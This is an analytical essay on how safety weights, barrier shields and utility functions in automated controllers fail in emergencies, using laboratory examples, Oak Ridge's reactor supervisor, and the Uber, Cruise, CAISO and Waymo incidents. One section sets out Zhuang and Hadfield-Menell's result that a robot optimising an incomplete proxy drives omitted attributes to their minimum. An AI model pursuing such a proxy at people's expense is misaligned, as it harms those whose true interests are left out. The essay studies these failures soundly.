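*EnergyShield* (Odema, Ferlez and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that saves energy in a self-driving car only when it can guarantee that the car will stay safe while it does so. Such a car needs large neural networks to see and steer, and research cited in the paper suggests that on-board computing can cut a car's range by up to 15%. The car could send its sensor data by radio to nearby computers instead, but a late reply might leave it too little time to avoid an obstacle.

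EnergyShield calculates how long the car can safely wait. While it waits, it holds its last steering and acceleration commands. The longest guaranteed wait *v* is the solution of

√2 × *L*ₕ × *F* × *v* × e^(*Lv*) = *h*

where *h* is the barrier value, *F* is how fast the car's state is changing, and *L*ₕ and *L* are upper limits on how sharply the barrier and the car's motion can change. A car far from an obstacle has a large *h* and can wait longer, while a larger *F* shortens the wait. If no reply arrives by the deadline, the car's own computer takes over, and a barrier-based shield corrects any unsafe steering. The system also predicts how long a reply will take and doesn't send data that would probably come back too late. A bad prediction wastes energy but can't extend the deadline.

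Odema and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator on a 100-metre track with four pedestrians as obstacles, with 35 runs per setting. When the main controller did all its computing on board, it finished without a collision in 65.7% of runs without the shield and 100% with it. When the researchers shifted the pedestrians' positions at random, the figures were 22.9% and 100%. The shielded car was also further from the centre of its lane, at about 2.9 metres on average compared with 0.9 metres without the shield.

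With the shield on, sending neural-network work to remote computers cut the energy the car used for that work by 24.3% if it sent new data as soon as a reply arrived, and by 54.6% if it always waited for the deadline first. Without the shield's steering corrections, the savings were only 20% and 40.4%, because the corrections lengthened the safe waiting times by turning the car away from obstacles. Within 4 metres of an obstacle, the system saved almost nothing, because it did nearly all the computing on board. A 50-millisecond queue at the remote computers cut the typical saving to about 7%.

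These results show that a safety layer needn't reduce energy savings and can sometimes increase them. However, the savings are for the networks only, not the whole car, and they exclude the energy that the remote computers use. The proof also assumes that the car knows its exact position and that the obstacle stands still. In the tests, the simulator supplied the positions directly, with an accuracy that no real sensor could match.

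### What the guarantee leaves out

A safety layer protects only against the hazards in its model. Suppose the laboratory's leak adds 15 ppm per minute instead of 10, and the optimiser keeps commanding the fans off. With *a* at 0.5, the barrier filter lets the gas pass the limit and settle at 60 ppm. Running the fans at full speed would have held it at 30 ppm. The filter leaves so little margin because it changes the optimiser's command as little as its model allows. The Simplex arrangement might let the gas exceed 50 ppm for less than a minute, but would then keep the fans at full speed.

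In their game for the water tank shield, Alshiekh and colleagues count any behaviour that the model rules out as a win for the controller, because the shield only has to work where the model holds. If the model is wrong and such behaviour occurs, a program that follows this rule literally lets the shield permit every action afterwards. An engineer would want to add a fallback, such as closing the valve and calling an operator.

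Protecting against one hazard can also worsen another, as when exhaust fans feed a fire. The IEC therefore asks designers to identify which states and sequences of the safety system's own actions would be hazardous. It also warns that automatic restarts after a trip can be dangerous, and says that a person should normally have to restart the process.

Another weakness is that an optimiser may trigger the safety system too often. In the calculation above, the safety system had to act only once in eleven years. If an energy optimiser ran close to the limit and triggered it every month, the same safety system would let gas escape about every eight years. When a safety system has to act more than once a year, HSE assesses it by failures per hour instead of failures per demand. Engineers who replace an old controller with an energy-saving one may therefore have to reassess the safety system, even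 if they haven't changed it.

### False trips

Every false evacuation costs the laboratory an extra 4,100 in resources and can itself cause harm, for example if someone leaves a heated experiment unattended. IEC tells designers to include any target for the frequency of such nuisance trips in the safety specification. Plants can reduce them by using several sensors and requiring some of them to agree. Suppose each sensor misses 5% of real leaks and gives a false alarm in 2% of weeks, independently of the others.

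| Rule for evacuating | Real leaks missed | False evacuations |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 5% | 1 a year |
| Either of two | 0.25% | 2 a year |
| Both of two | 9.75% | 1 in 48 years |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 1 in 16 years |

Requiring any two of three sensors to agree gives fewer missed leaks and fewer false evacuations than a single sensor. The other choices trade missed leaks against false evacuations, so whoever configures the safety system still has to weigh safety against disruption. If a real leak happens once in ten years, choosing "any two of three" over "either of two" implies a weight of at most 8.7 million kilowatt-hours per injury, or about $1.3 million at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Choosing "both of two" over "any two of three" implies a weight below about 9,400 kilowatt-hours per injury, or $1,400.

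After several false evacuations, laboratory managers may want to weaken the system, just as the developers of one self-driving test vehicle held back its emergency braking to avoid false alarms. The managers might have an operator confirm each alarm. HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to act correctly one time in ten, or one in a hundred at best. At the typical rate, confirmation would raise the share of missed leaks under the two-of-three rule from 0.7% to about 11%. Switching the system off for a tenth of the year would have the same effect. IEC requires designers to minimise the need for such bypasses and to protect the bypass switches with keys or passwords.

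Defenders of a separate system can accept that its settings contain a trade-off. They argue that people make this trade-off in advance and write it down, and that the optimiser can't revise it during an alarm to save electricity. Choosing these settings may also be easier than choosing a weight for the optimiser. A manager who puts the cost of an injury at $5,000 and one who puts it at $1 million would disagree about many of the optimiser's decisions, but both would choose the two-of-three rule.

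## How weights set for normal operation go wrong in an emergency

A safety system that can overrule the optimiser is needed only if the optimiser sometimes chooses badly. Defenders of a single utility function think good weights would make bad choices rare. But engineers often adjust the weights until the controller's choices look sensible on ordinary days, a practice that Hayes and colleagues criticise. Those choices are weak evidence of what the controller will do in an emergency.

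Suppose the laboratory's designers settle on a safety weight of 5,000 in this way. All the laboratory figures in this section are invented. At a routine alarm, with a 5% chance of a real leak, the penalty is 520 for carrying on, 420 for boosting the exhaust and 4,125 for evacuating, so the controller boosts the exhaust, as the designers wanted.

### A weight that routine alarms don't test

One day a second sensor confirms the leak, so its probability rises to 100%.

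| Action | Resource cost | Expected injuries | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 20 | 2 | 10,020 |
| Boost the exhaust | 320 | 0.4 | 2,320 |
| Evacuate | 4,120 | 0.02 | 4,220 |

The controller boosts the exhaust again and leaves people in a building with a known gas leak. Evacuating adds 3,800 more to the energy and disruption penalty than boosting does and is expected to prevent 0.38 more injuries, so the controller evacuates only if the safety weight is above 10,000.

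With a weight of 5,000, the controller would never evacuate for a leak of this size. It prefers evacuating to boosting the exhaust only when the probability exceeds 10,000/*w*, which here is 2, and no probability can be higher than 1. Years of routine alarms wouldn't reveal this, because a controller with a weight of 50,000 would also boost the exhaust at a 5% alarm. In a worsening leak, that controller would evacuate once the probability passed 20%.

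Routine testing can even lead an engineer to choose the worse weight. The controller boosts the exhaust once the probability that an alarm is real reaches 187.5/*w*, which is 3.75% for a weight of 5,000 and 0.375% for a weight of 50,000. If the laboratory has many faint alarms with a 1% chance of being real, the controller boosts the exhaust for all of them at the higher weight and none of them at the lower. An engineer who compares the electricity bills and sees no injuries with either weight will probably choose the lower one.

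I think a defender of the single function can fairly reply that nobody should have accepted a weight of 5,000, which equates an injury with $750 of electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The manager who answered an analyst's swing-weight questions arrived at 100,000, and a controller with that weight evacuates whenever the chance of a real leak is above 10%.

This means the confirmed leak counts against tuning weights by watching the controller's behaviour, but much less against weights that someone has stated as a trade-off and checked.

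### Live electricity prices

A weight can also be right when the designers set it and wrong later. Suppose the laboratory pays a live tariff, and the controller multiplies kilowatt-hours by the current price instead of by 1. If the price is *e* times its normal level, the costs at a 5% alarm are

carry on: 20*e* + 500

boost the exhaust: 220*e* + 200

The two costs are equal when *e* is 1.5. At 1.6 times the normal price, carrying on costs 532 and boosting costs 552, so the controller does not boost the fans. Electricity is often most expensive when the grid is short of supply, for example in a heatwave or after a power station fails. The same conditions can damage laboratory equipment, so the price may rise when a leak is more likely.

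In a confirmed leak, evacuating uses 100 kilowatt-hours less than boosting the exhaust, so the controller evacuates to save electricity when the price rises above 20 times normal. An engineer who later saw the evacuation in the log might conclude that the safety weight was high enough, but above 59 times the normal price the controller would carry on without evacuating.

Defenders of the controller can argue that it is applying its weights correctly, because preventing an injury does cost more when electricity is expensive. On this view, the example mainly illustrates the risk of narrow margins. A safety weight of 5,000 is a third above the switching weight of 3,750, so a modest rise in price can reverse the choice. With a weight of 50,000, the price would have to rise to 19.5 times its normal level to reverse it. Designers can also hold the energy weight at its normal value during an alarm.

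Some engineers have the opposite worry, that utility functions don't change enough. Cetiner and colleagues list this among the reasons few control engineers had adopted utility theory by 2015. They suggest updating the functions as plant conditions change, but add that nobody had yet demonstrated that doing so would be stable, reliable and safe in a plant like theirs.

### A safety scale with a maximum

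Designers who convert each attribute to a scale from 0 to 1 have to decide how to score a result worse than their planned worst case. Many programs record it as the worst case. Suppose the laboratory's controller counts at most one expected injury, which seems generous when a routine alarm involves 0.10. If the building then hosts an event with ten times as many people, expected injuries and lost person-hours rise tenfold, while energy use stays the same.

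| Chance of a real leak | Carry on | Boost the exhaust | Evacuate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,020 | 2,220 | 40,170 |
| 15% | 5,020 | 4,220 | 40,270 |
| 20% | 5,020 | 5,220 | 40,320 |
| 100% | 5,020 | 6,220 | 41,120 |

At a 5% chance of a leak, the controller boosts the exhaust as usual. Carrying on would cause one expected injury, the most that the controller can count, so its penalty stays at 5,020 however much more likely the leak becomes. The penalty for boosting keeps rising until it reaches the maximum too. Above 19%, carrying on has the lowest penalty, so the controller turns the fans back down as the evidence of a leak gets stronger. In a confirmed leak, it carries on even though 20 injuries are expected.

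Raising the weight on injuries doesn't help much. At a weight of 50,000, the penalties in a confirmed leak are 50,020 for carrying on, 51,220 for boosting the exhaust and 50,120 for evacuating, so the controller still carries on. It evacuates only when the weight is above 50,125, about five times what it would need without the maximum. No weight makes it boost the exhaust, because it counts one injury whether it boosts or carries on, and boosting uses 1,200 more in resources.

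Extending the scale can make each injury count for less, as described earlier. Designers avoid both problems if they set a weight per injury and don't cap the number of injuries counted. They also need to check the sensors, because a gas detector has a maximum reading, which limits any utility function based on it even if the software sets no limit.

### Attributes missing from the function

*How Can AI Systems Understand Human Values?* (Creighton, 2019) reports researcher Kaj Sotala's objection that systems built on utility functions assume fixed priorities. Someone who normally takes a longer route to save money would not do so when a heart attack sends them to the emergency room. Sotala concludes that advanced systems will need to understand when and why people's values shift.

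In another reading of the example, the driver's values haven't changed. If the delay raises the risk of death by one in a thousand, it costs $14,200 at the official American value of a statistical life, far more than any toll. A navigation program that counts only minutes and dollars leaves out this risk, and giving minutes a higher weight in emergencies would only roughly make up for the omission.

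Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove how harmful such omissions can become. In their model, the state of the world has *L* attributes that a person cares about, such as money, health and free time. The person's utility *U* rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state *s* is possible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a lowest possible level.

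The person gives a robot a simplified utility function, called a proxy, that covers only *J* of the *L* attributes. The robot changes the world step by step to maximize the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy.

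That may not be a disaster, since the lowest level could be tolerable. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which a loss is guaranteed. It concerns the set of possible states in which the person's utility is at least *u*, where *u* can be any level, however low. The theorem requires this set to be compact for every *u*, which here means roughly that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than *u*. If it is, a robot given any proxy that leaves something out eventually pushes the person's utility down to *u* or below, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the set isn't compact for some *u*, the guarantee fails for at least one incomplete proxy.

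The condition holds, for example, when utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, every extra unit of an attribute uses some minimum amount of resources, and the utility gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. It fails if two attributes can be exchanged one for one without limit, because the person then gains as much from one as they lose from the other.

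The paper's example is a system that recommends articles and videos. Its owner cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four amounts can total at most 100. The best split gives 5 to each, for a total utility of 20. If the system maximises a proxy that includes only revenue and quality, these rise to about 7.1 each, the other two fall to zero, and total utility drops to about 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulations, true utility rises at first and later falls below its starting level, whichever two attributes the proxy includes, so an engineer who stopped testing during the rise would approve the proxy.

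In the laboratory, the missing attribute might be the charge in a backup battery that can power the boosted exhaust during a power cut. If the utility function counts electricity from the grid but not from the battery, the controller saves grid electricity by running equipment from the battery. It soon keeps the battery almost empty, which nobody notices on ordinary days. If the power then fails during a 5% alarm, the controller cannot boost the exhaust. Carrying on costs 520 and evacuating costs 4,125, so it carries on, with five times the expected injuries that boosting would have left.

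The first theorem applies to the battery, but the damage is limited because the battery's charge can't fall below zero and the controller has few ways to affect anything else. The second theorem is more worrying for systems that can affect much more of the world. In either case, omitting an attribute does harm only if it competes for resources with the attributes in the utility function.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. The first is for the robot to keep every omitted attribute at its starting level, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. That would protect the battery, but designers can't easily protect attributes they haven't thought of. The second is for a person to keep revising the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the time. This guarantees improvement only if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.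 An emergency can easily break the second condition, since a gas leak may be over before anyone has revised the function.

### Wrong probabilities and short horizons

Even with a complete list of attributes and a sensible safety weight, the controller can underestimate the danger. Halving its estimate of the probability of a leak has the same effect on its choice as halving the safety weight.

With a weight of 5,000, the controller boosts the exhaust only if the probability that an alarm is real is at least 3.75%. Suppose it estimates that probability from past alarms, and 5 of the first 100 were real. If a faulty sensor then causes 34 false alarms in a row, the estimate falls to 5 in 134, or about 3.7%, and the controller does not boost the exhaust at the next alarm.

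The share of past alarms that were real is also a poor guide in unusual conditions. If an earthquake has just shaken the building, perhaps 60% of alarms are real. With a weight of 20,000, a controller using that probability would evacuate, at a cost of 4,360 compared with 5,120 for boosting. A controller still using 5% would calculate a cost of 4,140 for evacuating and 720 for boosting, so it would boost. To evacuate after the earthquake, it would need a weight above 200,000, which would also make it evacuate at every routine alarm.

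A planning horizon that is too short has a similar effect. Suppose the controller adds up costs over the next ten minutes, but the gas builds up slowly and only half of the injuries would happen in that time. If the resource costs all come early, then for a 5% alarm carrying on costs 270 and boosting costs 370, so the controller carries on. With a weight of 5,000, it makes this mistake whenever more than a quarter of the harm falls outside its horizon.

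Two errors can together change the controller's choice even if neither would alone. If the controller puts the probability at 4% instead of 5%, the effect is the same as lowering the weight to 4,000, and it still boosts the exhaust. A horizon that includes only 80% of the harm has the same effect. With both errors, the effective weight is 3,200, below the switching weight of 3,750, and the controller carries on without boosting the exhaust.

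### Oak Ridge's reactor supervisor

Several of these problems appear in Oak Ridge's supervisor program for a sodium-cooled reactor. The program is designed to keep the plant running after a fault without triggering an automatic shutdown, or trip. One part lists possible plans and estimates how likely each is to succeed. Another simulates the plans and scores them with a utility function.

In the 2015 version, Cetiner and colleagues score nine variables, including temperatures, sodium levels, pump pressure and the flow of water to the steam generators. They place each variable on a scale *x* from 0 to 1, with its normal value at 0.5 and its lowest and highest allowed values at the ends. For variables that can trigger a shutdown, the ends are the trip limits. The utility is a bell curve, stretched and shifted downwards:

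*u*(*x*) = *a* × *e*^(−(*x* − 0.5)²/(2*σ*²)) − *b*

Here *σ* is the spread of the curve, and *a* and *b* make the utility 1 at the normal value and 0 at the edges of the normal operating range. (The report prints a plus sign before *b*, but its worked values require a minus.) The temperature of the sodium leaving the core is normally 468.3°C, and its upper trip limit is 483.3°C. The formula gives these scores for the report's worked spread of 0.15 and for a spread of 0.20, which the report also plots:

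| Core outlet temperature | Spread 0.15 | Spread 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 468.3°C (normal) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 473.3°C (edge of normal range) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 478.3°C | −0.99 | −1.56 |
| 483.3°C (trip limit) | −1.16 | −2.26 |

In Cetiner and colleagues' formula, the utility can't fall below −*b*, which is about −1.17 for a spread of 0.15. They nevertheless describe their utilities as ranging down to minus infinity, so that a badly degraded variable can pull down the total. This safety scale also has a maximum penalty. The first five degrees above normal lower the utility by 1.00, while the last five before a trip lower it by only 0.18.

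Because the nine weights are identical, good scores on eight variables can outweigh a very bad score on the ninth. Suppose one plan keeps eight variables at their normal values but takes the core outlet temperature to its trip limit. It scores 8 − 1.16 = 6.84. A second plan scores 0.7 on all nine variables, for a total of 6.3, and its core outlet temperature is only about 2.5 degrees from normal. If both plans are equally likely to succeed, the supervisor chooses the first. With a spread of 0.20, the first plan would score 5.74 and the supervisor would choose the second. The shape of the curve therefore affects how much safety counts in the total, even when the weights stay the same.

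The width of the normal range also affects the score. The sodium level in the main loop is normally 12 metres, may vary between 10 and 14, and causes a trip at 9 or 15. Its normal range takes up more of its scale than the temperature's does. With the same spread of 0.15, a sodium level at the trip limit scores about −0.09, so a plan that is otherwise perfect scores 7.91. Testing many sets of weights against an existing procedure, as the researchers propose, could give sodium level more weight but would not change the shape of the curve.

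To guard against such choices, the supervisor filters out plans that cross a trip limit before it compares utilities. It also simulates each plan until the plant reaches a steady state and scores each variable at its worst value, which avoids the short-horizon problem. The filter still lets through a plan that stops just inside a limit, and the utility function gives that plan nearly the same score as one exactly at the limit. A small error in the simulation could then lead to a trip.

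A trip would normally be an unwanted shutdown rather than an accident. Under the requirements in the interim 2015 report, the supervisor may not perform any safety function, interfere with a safety system or override an operator. *A New Layer to the PRA*, a later paper on the same supervisor by Guler Yigitoglu, Muhlheim and colleagues, describes it as separate from the protection system, with automatic shutdown always the default outcome. The same arithmetic would have much more serious consequences in a controller without that protection.

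### Multiplying by the likelihood of success

The supervisor multiplies each plan's weighted total by the plan's likelihood of success:

*U* = *p* × (*w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*₉*u*₉)

Multiplying a plan's total by its chance of success favors the more reliable of two plans with equal totals, but only if the totals are positive. If two plans both total −0.5, and one has a 90% chance of success and the other 50%, they score −0.45 and −0.25, so the supervisor picks the plan that is more likely to fail. Totals are most likely to be negative when a serious fault has pushed several variables out of their normal ranges, so ordinary tests could easily miss the error.

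In their final report, *Supervisory Control System for Multi-Modular Advanced Reactors*, Cetiner, Muhlheim and colleagues (2016) keep the formula and demonstrate the supervisor on a simulated fault. A turbine valve drifts towards closed and cuts the steam flow by about a quarter. The first plan reduces the water supply to one steam generator and the power of its reactor, and has a 0.8902 likelihood of success. The second briefly sends steam past the turbine to the condenser while power comes down, and has a 0.887 likelihood of success.

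The second plan won easily, with a total of 0.98 for the two reactors compared with 0.17 for the first. These totals leave out the likelihoods, but including them would give 0.87 and 0.15, so the second plan would still win. The choice looks sensible, because steam pressure, normally 66 bar, peaked at about 76 bar under the second plan and almost 84 bar under the first.

The simulation results show that the weaknesses in the arithmetic can occur in practice. Under the first plan, one reactor's total was −0.0047. The other's was 0.17, although two of its four variables were outside their normal ranges. The simulation also covered only four of the nine variables. Cetiner and colleagues held the sodium properties and flow rates constant to simplify the model, so no plan could lose points for a falling sodium level. This simplification is reasonable in a feasibility demonstration, but a plant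 would need all nine variables.

The sign error comes from treating failure as worth zero. An expected utility would add a term for failure:

*p* × (utility if the plan succeeds) + (1 − *p*) × (utility if it fails)

Without the second term, failure scores better than success whenever success has a negative utility. If the designers give failure a utility of −2, the two plans that each total −0.5 score −0.65 and −1.25, and the supervisor picks the first, which has a 90% chance of success.

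## What real emergencies and accidents show

The weaknesses in Oak Ridge's reactor supervisor appeared only in simulation. Accidents are stronger evidence, but people outside the company rarely know how the controller weighed safety against disruption. Of the four emergencies below, only the one in California's electricity market involved documented weights. The other three involve driverless cars, which investigators and companies have described as following fixed rules. These rules are still relevant because a rule for when to brake or stop implies how much disruption is acceptable to avoid a given harm, as an evacuation threshold does in the laboratory.

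### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself, with an employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes the data the car recorded.

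Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the system held back its brakes for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms, which would make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. If the danger remained after that second, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually, even if braking hard would have made the collision less severe.

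| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Object classified as | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown | Standing still, not in the way | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown by turns | Standing still or in the next lane | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown | Standing still, partly in the way | Plan to steer around it |
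| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the way | One-second wait begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the way | Alert and gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel |

The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was steadily crossing the road.

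A rough calculation from the recorded speeds, which is not the NTSB's, suggests that this perception error made the collision unavoidable and that the braking rules made it more severe. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 48 metres from the point of collision and needed about 42 metres to stop within its own braking limits, so it could have stopped if it had predicted her path correctly at that moment. At 1.2 seconds, only about 22 metres remained, and no permitted braking could have prevented the collision. Without the one-second wait, the car would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. Without the wait and with the faster build-up of braking that Uber later allowed, it would have hit her at about 23 mph.

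Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the system might have avoided her less often in reality. Still, the NTSB concluded that switching the system off without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection.

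The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash, and an account of hers was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The agency listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had also made a trade-off in staffing when it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one in late 2017, which allowed it to run more cars.

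The worry about false alarms had some basis. Between September 2016 and the crash, Uber's cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB did not attribute those collisions to needless braking, but a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a rear-end collision.

After the crash, Uber removed the wait, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision and kept Volvo's system on. It also made the software remember an object's earlier positions and put a second person back in the car. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the wait. This suggests that the wait had prevented few of them, although by then Uber was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph, and had improved the car's perception.

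### Cruise's pullover in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her pinned beneath it and dragged her 20 feet (Fortune, 2024). She survived with severe injuries. Pulling over normally clears the lane for other traffic, so the crash looks at first like a similar trade-off, in which the designers may have given too much weight to avoiding disruption.

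The findings of Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for the company, don't support that reading. According to Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, Exponent found that the car failed to detect where the woman was and misidentified both its own position and the part of it that had hit her. IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* reports that the car, as a result, classified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. The design already included the right response, and the car would have used it if it had classified the collision correctly.

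This was therefore an error of perception. A higher safety weight would probably not have prevented it, just as it would not help a laboratory controller whose gas sensor is blocked. A different rule might have helped, because Exponent found that the car had tracked the woman accurately before the first driver hit her. Engineers could require a car to stay put after an impact until someone has accounted for every pedestrian it was tracking nearby. This rule would sometimes block lanes unnecessarily, but much less often than a ban on moving after any contact.

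The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, one of the department's stated reasons was that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise stopped operating its cars. It dismissed many of its leaders and then cut 24% of its workforce (Koopman, 2024).

### Penalty prices in California's electricity market

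The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs most of the state's grid and a market that schedules power stations, imports and exports. Its software looks for the cheapest schedule that meets many requirements, such as supplying local demand and delivering agreed exports. In a shortage, no schedule can meet them all, so each requirement has a penalty price, a charge in dollars for every megawatt-hour by which the schedule falls short. This price works like the charge *r* for exceeding the laboratory's limit on injuries.

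Suppose, using invented prices, that the grid is short by 1,000 megawatt-hours, and the penalty is $110 per megawatt-hour for cutting exports and $100 for cutting local supply. Cutting exports would add $110,000 to the total and cutting local supply $100,000, so local customers bear the whole shortage. They would also bear all of it if the export penalty were $1,000. Because each charge is proportional to the amount cut, only the order of the penalties matters here, and in a shortage they behave much like a strict ranking. CAISO uses penalty prices to represent priorities.

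On 14 August 2020, during a heatwave across the western United States, CAISO's operators told utilities to cut about 1,000 megawatts of demand. The operators had not ordered cuts for a system-wide shortage since 2001. They ordered another 500 megawatts of cuts the next day. Utilities began restoring power after about an hour on the first day and about 20 minutes on the second.

CAISO's *Report on system and market conditions, issues and performance* (2020), by the operator's independent market monitor, shows how exports came to rank above local customers. Traders can arrange exports a day ahead or on the day itself. An export with no contracted power station behind it ranked below local demand in either market. But if the day-ahead market accepted it, it automatically moved above local demand the next day. If the trader had agreed to pay any market price, the export's penalty price was then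 $1,050 per megawatt-hour, compared with $1,100 for a similar export with a contracted power station. CAISO runs a reliability check for enough physical supply between the two markets, but an earlier software change had unintentionally weakened it, and it let through exports that no physical supply supported.

In each of the three hours with power cuts, close to 3,000 megawatts of exports without capacity contracts ranked above local demand. That is three times the cut on the first day and six times the cut on the second, but a different ranking would not necessarily have prevented the cuts. In a joint analysis, CAISO and two state agencies found "no single root cause". Planners had not allowed for such extreme heat, their rules overestimated how much solar power would be available in the evening, and several large gas-fired units failed suddenly.

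Much of the exported power also came back. During the cuts, California received an average of 1,346 megawatts on the first day and 530 on the second through a separate regional market, mostly from the south-western areas that had bought exports. CAISO's operators could have cut exports by hand but rarely do. Cutting an export can force them to cut an import on the same line, and neighbours who lose power may refuse to help in the next emergency. Those neighbours were in the same heatwave, so cutting exports might only have moved the blackout to another state.

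CAISO changed the ranking on 5 September, as another heatwave arrived. Exports that failed the reliability check lost their priority over local demand. Over the next three days, this reduced scheduled exports by up to 1,500 megawatts in some hours. CAISO ordered no power cuts, although it had forecast higher demand than on 14 and 15 August. The market monitor believed the change had played a key role in improving supply. CAISO had also taken other steps, including suspending a form of purely financial trading that could increase exports, so the results from those three days do not isolate the effect of the new ranking.

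This is the clearest example of a weighting error among the four cases. The software ranked local supply below exports because its penalty prices were set in that order, which was wrong for exports not backed by a power station. But the documented harm is lost electricity, and the market monitor did not estimate how many people the power cuts injured.

### Driverless cars in a power cut

In the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, the rule at fault was meant to make the cars safer, the reverse of the pattern in Tempe. A substation fire cut power to almost a third of the city and put its traffic lights out. Waymo ran about 1,000 driverless taxis there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and had designed them to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may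 also send a remote worker a request to confirm that its choice is safe. The company introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when it had fewer cars.

The checks had worked in smaller power cuts. This time so many cars sent help requests at once that a backlog formed, and the cars waited in the road. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that more than 1,500 cars were stuck for two minutes or more. Waymo had fewer cars than that in the city, so the figure probably counts stops rather than individual cars.

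A calculation with invented figures shows how suddenly such a queue can form. Suppose 70 remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. If each of 1,000 cars asks for help after every ten minutes of driving, the workers keep up, and about 50 cars are stopped at any moment. If the cars ask after every five minutes, the workers can't keep up, and the queue grows until about 300 cars are stopped, six times as many as before, each for just over two minutes.

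The stopped cars endangered people outside them. According to a summary of a March 2026 public hearing on the power cut by SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire itself. Workers had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, and one emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold to Waymo's hotline.

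The public accounts describe a fixed rule for requesting confirmation. They don't mention a weighted utility function or suggest that the cars failed to detect the dark traffic lights. Philip Koopman, who also studied the Cruise crash, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The rule accounted for the risk that one car might cause a crash at one junction, but not for the effect of hundreds of waiting cars on an ambulance. An attribute was missing, as with the laboratory's uncounted backup battery. A higher weight on crashes would have produced more requests and a longer queue.

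Waymo suspended its service during the December power cut. Its director of product management said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that in a regional power cut, the company can now tell its cars to cross dark junctions without asking. Waymo says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the December power cut, and told KQED that they did so without incident.

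That record is reassuring but limited. Even if none of 7,000 independent crossings led to a crash, the true crash rate could be as high as about one in 2,300, at the 95% confidence level. Some of those crossings may have followed a remote check, so the record doesn't show how safe the cars are without one. The new rule trades some additional crash risk at each junction for clearer roads. That may well be the better choice, but Waymo hasn't published the figures needed to judge it.

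At the hearing, the city's emergency and fire departments also asked Waymo to connect its software to their "avoid the area" notices, but the company would not commit. Since July 2026, a state law has required operators of driverless cars to provide a phone line on which emergency workers can reach a person within 30 seconds. The day before the hearing, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. KQED mentions the incident but gives no cause, so it can't be used as evidence about any particular rule.

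### What the cases imply for the four views

The Tempe crash gives some support to using a single utility function. A controller that adds up expected harm scores hitting someone at 23 mph as less bad than hitting them at 39, so with any reasonable safety weight it would have braked. Uber's rule didn't account for that difference. It resembled a constraint with no fallback, because it stopped calling for hard braking once the car could no longer avoid the collision. Engineers who prefer constraints could fix this by adding a recovery mode.

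The California case gives less support to either stated weights or strict priority. The penalty prices were explicit and an expert could have questioned them at any time, as defenders of stated weights ask, but the wrong order of priorities lasted until after the power cuts. A strict ranking would have done no better, because it protects only what its designers put at the top, and the software already behaved as if it had one.

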